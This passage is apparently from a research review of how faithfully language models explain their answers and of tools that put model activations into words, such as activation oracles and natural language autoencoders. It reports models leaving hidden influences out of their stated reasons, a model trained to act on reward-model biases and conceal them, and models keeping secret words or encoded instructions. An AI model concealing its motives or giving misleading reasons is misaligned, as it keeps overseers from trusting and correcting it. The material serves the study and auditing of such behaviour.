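All 15 models stated the decision most often when a summary was in the user's message, and least often when they had to infer the preference from a tool's output. To measure how often tailoring went unstated, Gema and colleagues calculated

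unstated tailoring = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that follow the hint and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If half of the answers follow the hint and 60 percent of those state it, unstated tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It was higher for tool output than for user messages on every model, by between 0.03 and 0.21.

An instruction to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because they more often tailored their answers in response to user messages without saying so.

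Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score how likely each answer was to be tailored. It scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one about 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving it the chain of thought as well as the answer raised that rate by at most 2 percentage points.

Failing the hint test is strong evidence that an explanation left out a cause, if the test includes a control. Passing is much weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, because a model that mentions a conspicuous hint may still leave out everything else that influenced its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test will stop working as models improve, because it needs models that fall for hints. The test still works for preferences, which 43 to 58 percent of the answers in Gema and colleagues'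 study followed.

### Unfaithful reasons without a hint

People rarely plant misleading hints in their questions, so the results might not carry over to normal use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions by asking each one in two directions. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" 198 times out of 200 and gave the correct reason, that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "no" 126 times out of 200. In the published example, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

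Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no", and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short chain of thought.

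These conditions detect only systematic contradictions, so the low rates don't show that the rest of the reasoning was faithful. Some of the contradictions may also be innocent, because a different wording may bring up different facts from a model's training. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled this out. But they could partly predict the lean from activations recorded before the reasoning began, which suggests that the models often produced arguments to fit an answer that was already likely.

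### Inserting a word that changes the answer

The insertion test uses small edits instead of hints. Atanasova and colleagues gave a model a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, followed by the sentence "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled the pair "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. When they inserted "blue" to make the second sentence "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changed to "contradiction", with the explanation "A man is not a tall person." The inserted word changed the label but doesn't appear in the explanation.

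To find such words, they trained a second model to suggest insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. In one set-up on e-SNLI, they found an insertion that changed the answer for 67.3 percent of the test items. In 55.0 percent of those cases, the explanation didn't contain the inserted words, so 37.0 percent of all items had a demonstrably unfaithful explanation. The highest figures on two sets of common-sense questions were 51.9 and 59.0 percent. The models were small and trained on human explanations, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

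An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by changing how the model uses the rest of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare and that the explanation should mention the word even then.

Siegel and colleagues found a more serious flaw. A model that copies its whole input into every explanation gets a perfect score, because its explanations always include the inserted word. The test also doesn't measure how far the probabilities move. A word that raises the probability of an answer from 49 to 51 percent counts, because it changes the model's top choice, while one that raises it from 1 to 49 percent doesn't.

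They therefore measured the size of each shift. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the insertion, the shift is

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over every answer y.

With two possible answers, going from 49 to 51 percent is a shift of 0.02, and going from 1 to 49 percent is a shift of 0.48. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model that mentions every word now gains nothing, because its explanations don't distinguish the words that mattered from those that didn't.

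Using the correlation changed the results for Llama 2 70B. By the original measure, its explanations looked slightly better on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, than on e-SNLI, because they left out the decisive word in 24.1 percent of cases on ECQA and 29.3 percent on e-SNLI. But the correlation was only 0.083 on ECQA, compared with 0.411 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they often contained the decisive word along with many irrelevant ones.

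Writing the reasons first did not reliably help. On e-SNLI, Llama 2 70B scored 0.411 when it answered first and 0.304 when it explained first. On a task that involved spotting nonsensical sentences, it scored higher when it explained first, at 0.238 compared with 0.172. Both versions of the test only check whether a word appears in the explanation, so an explanation that uses the word in a nonsensical argument still passes.

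### Comparing the reasons given with measured effects

Single words describe reasons like "her age" or "his experience" only crudely. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whole concepts. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and left everything else unchanged, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 percent. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

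In the full method, another language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The target model answers each version 50 times. If x is the original question and x′ the rewritten one, the effect of the change is

Σ P(y | x′) ln [P(y | x′) / P(y | x)], summed over every answer y.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is 0 if the change makes no difference. For the nursing example, it is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. Matton and colleagues average the effect over all the changes to a concept and record how often the explanations present that concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the average effect and that frequency across concepts.

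They tried this on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

There are too few questions to say which model is best. The uncertainty range for GPT-3.5 on the social bias questions, for instance, is 0.42 to 1.00.

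Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. One man was checking the oven, the other was asking for help with measurements, and GPT-4o had to say who was generally incompetent. It almost always answered "undetermined". Its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answer, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. GPT-4o had said the original question was too ambiguous to answer, but that can't fully explain its answer, since the question was just as ambiguous without the wealth. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgements about social groups.

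In a medical case, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, at 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor would probably still find the explanations sensible.

This test can show what kind of reason an explanation leaves out, which a single score doesn't. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the social bias questions, yet its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. The method has trouble with concepts that tend to occur together. Like erasure, it can also miss both of two causes when either would have been enough, because it changes one concept at a time.

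### Predicting what the model will do next

Most of the evidence so far suggests that a model's stated reasons don't match what moved its answer. Mayne and colleagues argue that an explanation can leave things out and still be useful if it helps a reader predict how the model will behave in similar cases. In the loan example, a reader told "your debts are too high" would expect the model to also refuse someone with the same debts and a normal year of birth. The model would approve that person, so the explanation would make the reader's prediction worse.

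They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in only a few details, and mostly came from real records, to avoid unnatural combinations. A second language model saw the target model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the normalised gain is

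(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30 percent, so they eliminated 30 percent of the errors.

The explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar comparison with both human readers and language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe those results as positive too. Some of the remaining error arises because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, which had a gain of 35.6 percent, even a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8 percent.

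For the ten models with published figures, between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved. The gains from explanations also varied by subject, from 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent on diabetes, so the average can overstate how much explanations help on a particular subject.

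Mayne and colleagues then tested whether the explanations contained privileged information. They replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. So another model with access only to the question and the answer could provide around nine tenths of the benefit.

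Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making, but it might have a simpler cause. A model that strongly associates chest pain with heart disease will tend to weigh it heavily when answering and mention it when explaining, even if the explanation uses no information retained from the decision. Explanations from another model with slightly different medical associations would predict the first model's answers a little less well. Either way, the explanations are useful for prediction, which is what the researchers set out to show.

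### Is it only consistency?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue more broadly that existing tests of this sort measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The tests change the input and check whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, but they don't examine how the model produced either. A model might compute its answer in one way and its explanation in another, and the two could still agree.

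Several tests gave widely different results on the same 11 models and five tasks. This casts doubt on the view that all the tests measure one property, although tests for different kinds of failure would also disagree.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. If "1899" contributes heavily to a refusal but hardly at all to an explanation about debts, the score is low. This gets somewhat closer to the model's processing, but Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim that it measures faithfulness either.

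The objection seems right about explanations that pass the tests, but it is weaker against those that fail, because a controlled hint test does establish a cause. If adding a professor's opinion changes the answer and the explanation attributes the answer to something else, the explanation is wrong about the cause, regardless of how the network works internally. Parcalabescu and Frank also doubt that a model should be expected to report a hint it doesn't recognise. They may be right, but the explanation still doesn't tell the user what changed the answer.

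### Comparing written reasons with activations

Tracing a model's internal computations could settle some of these cases. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The traces showed that the model had sometimes made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, which was not apparent from its text.

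Tracing computations is slow, so *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic detector. It runs a question and its chain of thought through a language model and records activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. A technique called the Jacobian lens then estimates which words each activation makes the model more likely to write later. From pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question, the detector learns which words are associated with faithful reasoning. On one dataset, these included "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then predicts whether a new chain is faithful, based on how strong these words are at each layer and stage of the reasoning and how their strength changes.

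Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 0.5. Over five datasets, the detector averaged 0.749 with activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B, while the best competing methods reached 0.655 and 0.644. Language models that judged the written text alone averaged about 0.58 and 0.50.

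These are clear improvements, but the activations often come from a model that didn't write the reasoning. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B processed chains of thought written mostly by other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Activations from Qwen and Llama can show how a small model represents the text, for example whether the reasoning stays close to the question, but they can't contain privileged information about how GPT-4o-mini reached its answer.

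The labels also have problems. On one dataset, a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges a planted hint, so the detector learns to predict the result of a hint test. On the other four, human experts decided which chains were faithful without access to the models' internal states.

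## How can a second model put a network's internal state into words?

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then replaces the list at each position with a new list of the same length, called an activation. Because the lengths match, a researcher can copy an activation from the target model into a second language model's input, in place of a token's embedding. The rest of that input is ordinary text.

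In the loan case, the researcher would run the woman's form through the target model, save the activation at the last word, and insert it before the question "What kind of applicant is this?" This activation, a list of numbers, is all the second model receives about the form. The second model is usually a copy of the target model, because a copy already works with activations in the same format.

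Researchers also have simpler tools for reading activations, but these can't produce a sentence. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect one property, so researchers must first choose the property and collect labelled examples. The logit lens produces a list of likely words by taking an activation from a middle layer and applying the calculation that the model normally uses after its last layer to choose the next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this calculation is designed for activations in the last layer's format, and those in the middle layers may be organised quite differently.

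### Reading activations without training

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary language model can describe an activation if the surrounding text is chosen well. One prompt, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", sets up a pattern of repeating each item. The researcher runs the model on this prompt and, at a chosen layer, replaces the activation at the question mark with the one to be read. The model continues the pattern and writes a word for the inserted activation. Researchers can use other prompts to get other information. For example, if the prompt is "The largest city in x" and an activation for "United States" replaces the one at x, the model should write "New York City".

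Descriptions of the same position at successive layers show how a meaning builds up. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave the model Vicuna 13B the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the activation at the last word, and inserted it into a prompt that asks for short descriptions. The activations from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom". At layer 4 the model described a title held by queens, and at layer 6 it described Diana herself, including her dates and humanitarian work. By then, the activation at "Wales" had evidently picked up information from the earlier words. It may not have contained her dates, though, because the model that writes the description has its own knowledge of Diana. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that this model can add information that the activation didn't hold.

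They also compared the method with probes on 12 sets of facts. It was significantly more accurate on six sets and significantly less accurate on one. When naming companies' chief executives, it was right 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for the probe. The comparison somewhat favors the new method. Its answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens when the activation was inserted at one or more of the layers tried, while the probe produced only one answer. Half of the sets also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

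Another of their experiments shows that the model can use an inserted activation to answer a question. Vicuna 13B often failed on questions with two steps, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script, even when it could answer each step separately. The researchers took the activation from the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it after "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from 19.57 to 50 percent. Telling the model to think step by step gave 35.71 percent. They had only 46 such questions and again counted an answer as correct if any combination of layers produced it, but the result suggests that the activation already held something like "Microsoft".

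At about the same time, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed *SelfIE*, a similar method that prompts a model to summarize an activation. They gave Llama 2 70B a message made of placeholder tokens, replaced the placeholders with the activation, and let the model continue a reply that began "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

A language model tends to keep writing once it has started. If the activation stands for Mount Everest, the summary may be "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", and the reader can't tell whether tourism was in the activation. Chen and colleagues therefore score each token tᵢ of the summary by how much the activation raised its probability:

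score(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | earlier tokens, activation) − P(tᵢ | earlier tokens, no activation).

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.9 with the activation and 0.1 without it, while "attraction" has a probability of 0.7 either way, because it often follows "popular tourist". "Everest" scores 0.8 and "attraction" scores 0, so only "Everest" should count as part of the reading.

To check the summaries, Chen and colleagues used descriptions of scenes from text-based games and had the model choose which of two states an object was in. It was right 60 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the layer, about as good as a probe trained on 100 examples. They conclude that the method is faithful to the information in the activations. But guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so the lower end of that range is a weak result.

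Neither method trains the model to read activations, so an inserted activation is unlike any input the model was trained on. Barez and colleagues point out that this can distort or lose part of the information. The obvious remedy is to train the model on this task.

### Questions with known answers

Training the second model requires activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody knows the correct descriptions in advance. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, addressed this by putting known content in the prompt. They had a GPT model write an instruction, such as one to reply with "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and placed it before an ordinary message. The GPT model also wrote questions and answers about the instruction. In this example, a question might be how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer that it highlights a sense of self-assured victory.

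The target model then processed the instruction and the message, and the researchers saved its activations. Finally they fine-tuned a copy of the target model, which means that they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The copy received the activations h and a question q, and training made the known answer a₁, a₂, …, aₙ as probable as possible by reducing

−Σ log P(aₜ | h, q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n.

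This is the same kind of formula as the one for learning from human-written explanations, but that one used nothing from inside the network. The verbalizer has to work from the network's activations because the instruction isn't in its input. Pan and colleagues compare this to training a model on questions and answers about images, with activations in place of the images.

The formula still rewards a correct answer however the verbalizer arrives at it, so if the activation doesn't contain the answer, the verbalizer's best strategy is to guess well. The training also requires someone to know the answers in advance, which limits it to information that researchers can plant.

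### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept this approach but made the training much broader, because they wanted the verbalizer to answer questions unlike any in its training. Its input is the number of the layer the activations come from, one placeholder token per activation, and a question.

They insert the activation by adding it to what is already at the placeholder, just after the second layer. If h is the verbalizer's own activation at the placeholder and v is the activation from the target model, the new value is

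h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h. For example, let h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20). Then v / ‖v‖ = (0, 1), and h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The result would be the same with v = (0, 2000). Activations from different layers and models can differ greatly in length, so rescaling v this way saves the researchers from adjusting the scale each time. It also discards any information carried by v's length. Karvonen and colleagues add v to h instead of replacing h because replacement made the activations grow too large during training.

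The training data are of three kinds:

- Questions about planted instructions, taken from Pan and colleagues.
- Yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" for a film review.
- Context prediction, in which the verbalizer receives the activations from a stretch of 1 to 20 tokens and has to write the 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after it.

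Any collection of text can supply examples for context prediction, because the surrounding text is the answer and no labels are needed. The full training set has about a million examples. Training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. To test whether variety helps apart from quantity, Karvonen and colleagues trained one verbalizer on 400,000 examples without context prediction and another on 400,000 examples of all three kinds. The verbalizer trained on the more varied set did better on most measures, and training on the full set improved results further.

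In their main test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it, and the word is not in the prompt either. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model. Karvonen and colleagues ran each copy on prompts meant to elicit the word, passed the activations to the oracle, and asked it a single question. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens.

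In another test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B received extra instructions in an encoded form, followed them, and never revealed them. The oracle identified these hidden instructions with 59 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The gain is modest, but the earlier methods needed up to four steps hand-tuned for each task.

The oracle, which reads activations, matched or beat the best method that doesn't use them on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. That method, which had the model itself complete a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is", did better on the third. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly without indicating uncertainty.

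### Better questions for the oracle

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the trouble to the training questions. They argue that the activations often don't contain the details needed to answer Pan and colleagues' questions, so the training may teach the oracle to be vague or to guess. The questions also cover what a user's prompt specified rather than the target model's reasoning.

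Their replacement starts from a chain of thought that the target model wrote. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits it in two and writes a question about the second part. The question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations from that part. For example, it could be about which approach the target model is going to try next.

They changed three other things. The oracle now receives activations from five neighbouring layers just past the middle of the network, whereas Karvonen and colleagues used one layer at a time. For context prediction, it is trained on text generated by the target model instead of web pages. The inserted activation is also twice as strong, so the formula becomes h′ = h + 2‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖, and the example above gives (3, 14).

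To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built a set of tests called AObench and adjusted the scores for guessing. The original recipe scored 0.244, and the full new recipe scored 0.435. Changing only the questions raised the score to 0.310, the largest single step. They designed both the training and the tests, which reflect their view of what an oracle should be good at. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and care more that the new oracle gives specific answers and sticks to the question.

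They also recommend supplying more activations, and asking repeatedly and accepting only answers that recur. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. In the Taboo game, an oracle reading a single activation was right 46.6 percent of the time. When at least eight of ten attempts had to agree, it answered in only 19.4 percent of cases, but 94.3 percent of those answers were right.

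### Descriptions that can be turned back into numbers

An oracle needs a question, so the researcher must already suspect something. It also needs training examples with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) need neither. They judge a description by whether another network can rebuild the activation from it.

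A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and outputs a list of numbers ĥ that should be as close to h as possible. It has the target model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a final linear step. If the description of the loan activation left out the applicant's age, and the age was a large part of the activation, ĥ would be further from h.

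Training both networks from scratch fails because the verbalizer writes nonsense at first, and the reconstructor can't learn from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". They cut off many texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would use there to predict what comes next. For a text about Korean history that broke off inside the word "Joseon", Claude's list included the need to complete the name of the dynasty. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

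Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so at this stage the verbalizer learns to reproduce one model's guesses about another. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries also set the style of the descriptions, which remain short paragraphs with topic headings even after much further training.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, does the rest. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and each earns the reward

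r = −‖h − ĥ‖².

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version for the model Qwen3-8B that uses eight descriptions per activation. Suppose there are only four, with errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so training makes the description with error 0.3 more likely and the one with error 0.5 less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary supervised learning, with the true activation as the correct answer.

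This reward doesn't require English, so the two networks could develop a private code. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the style of the warm start. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities and those it gave just after the warm start. If a description rebuilds the activation a little better but reads like gibberish, the penalty outweighs the improvement.

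### How much of the activation survives

The standard score for the round trip is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. The bottom of the fraction is the variance, which is the error of a lazy reconstructor that ignores the description and always outputs the average. An FVE of 0 means that the descriptions were no help, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. If the average error is 0.3 and the variance is 1.0, the FVE is 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.7.

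The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the score depends only on direction, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. For two vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ)), so an error of 0.3 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.85. The score also depends on how varied the activations are. With a variance of 0.5, an error of 0.3 would give an FVE of only 0.4.

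After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested on three Claude models. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

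An FVE of 0.7 means that the text as a whole carries enough information for the reconstructor to get the direction roughly right. The descriptions do contain confabulations, and the score is not the share of sentences that are true.

Using an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to read more than about ten thousand positions in one conversation. However, the researcher doesn't have to ask a leading question. If someone asks an oracle whether the target model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the question suggests it. An autoencoder's description that mentions Russian without such a question is stronger evidence.

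Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined the two methods by fine-tuning verbalizers from their autoencoders on Pan and colleagues' questions. These verbalizers did better than a Claude model with no previous training in reading activations. But training on context prediction often worked about as well and took fewer resources, so the autoencoder isn't yet a practical way to make an oracle.

### Why a model answered in Russian

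Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language to messages written entirely in English. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but that word did not appear to be the trigger. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian at positions before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

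The researchers then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted the languages named in the descriptions. The language of the coming reply appeared well before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the verbalizer wasn't naming languages at random. The model seemed to consistently represent the user's first language as something other than English.

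This led the researchers to guess that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but forgotten to translate the replies. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind. Retraining without those examples would test the explanation more directly, but the researchers knew what to search for only because of the descriptions, and it's hard to see what question to an oracle would have pointed them to the same cause.

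### Finding a hidden motive

The other use is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden motive and an auditor tries to discover it. The team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on data that included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the Haiku model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

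The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to show in its report that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor with an autoencoder but no access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without an autoencoder, auditors won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate into a recipe, read the activations across the reply, and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

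This is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed more than four times out of five, and the set-up gave it some help. The researchers trained the autoencoder at the layer where earlier work had shown that this model represents reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained at a later layer produced descriptions of individual habits but never of the motive behind them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. The researchers had also changed the grading rules so that evidence from activations would count, though this seems fair because the old rules favoured evidence from training data.

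The benefit also depends on what else the auditor can use. When it could search the part of the training data that contained the invented study, it often typed in "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. Autoencoders helped the auditor connect the model's odd habits to a motive, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found.

### Reading the difference between two models

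Suppose the bank made its loan model by fine-tuning a general language model on past decisions. It might want to know what the fine-tuning changed. One way to find out is to run the same text x through both models and subtract:

Δ = h_fine-tuned(x) − h_original(x).

Taking the difference between a model's internal states before and after fine-tuning cancels out whatever both versions represent in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the difference to an oracle and asked what was happening in the text, and another agent used the answers to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. The agent's conclusions scored an average of 2 out of 5, enough to name the subject. A specialised method that needs about 100 trial runs to tune scored the same.

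Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to autoencoders. An autoencoder is trained only on whole activations, so they first checked whether its descriptions reflect the addition and subtraction of activations. They took one word's activation, subtracted a second word's and added a third's, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the word's own position, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions named the expected answer (here "queen"), and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The answer usually appeared even when descriptions of the third word's activation alone never included it.

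Training a new autoencoder for every fine-tuned copy of a model would be very expensive, so they also checked whether the original model's autoencoder works on a fine-tuned copy. It usually does if the fine-tuning was light. On Taboo versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the FVE rose by about 0.1, but on Taboo versions of Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by 0.31 for prompts about the game. The autoencoder failed completely on a version of Qwen2.5 that had heavy additional training on computer code. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without any subtraction, autoencoders applied unchanged to 12 Taboo models named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

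With subtraction, Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models. They used only neutral prompts and counted a success if any of four descriptions contained the word. The method worked best at positions before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor wouldn't have to think of the right question. Some successes mean little, such as finding "book" in the model whose secret was "book", because the autoencoders mentioned that word for nearly every model.

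They then trained the autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B further on six Taboo models and many word analogies, with a bonus for descriptions that contained the right word. On seven Taboo models left out of training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, and the descriptions rarely named another model's secret word. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

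The autoencoders did less well at identifying bad advice. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared them with an oracle, an agent that could only prompt the models, and the Activation Difference Lens, which combines the logit lens, untrained reading in the style of Patchscopes, and pushing the model's activations along the difference. The grades run from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuned to give | Activation Difference Lens | Activation Oracle | Autoencoder | Prompts only |
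|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Advice to take risks in extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The best method on average needs no training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined the autoencoder's descriptions to see what had gone wrong and found that most open with a label for the kind of text, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Such labels appear in nearly all of them, while only some descriptions mention the subject of the fine-tuning, and only in passing, so the agent that reads the descriptions mistakes the labels for the main finding. The labels probably come from the warm start, because the instructions for Claude's summaries listed genre among the suggested features.

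## Do descriptions of internal states report what the model computed or only what it read?

Suppose the bank's verbalizer takes an activation from the end of the loan form and writes, "The applicant is extremely old." The form gives her year of birth as 1899, so anyone who read it could have written the same sentence. The bank needs the verbalizer to report privileged information, which a reader couldn't get from the form, such as the fact that her age is about to cause a refusal.

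The verbalizer can answer correctly without using anything the model computed about the form. It may recover the form's text from the activation and answer from that text. It may also rely on its own training, since it is a complete language model that learned a great deal about the world before receiving any activation.

### A model that has only the text

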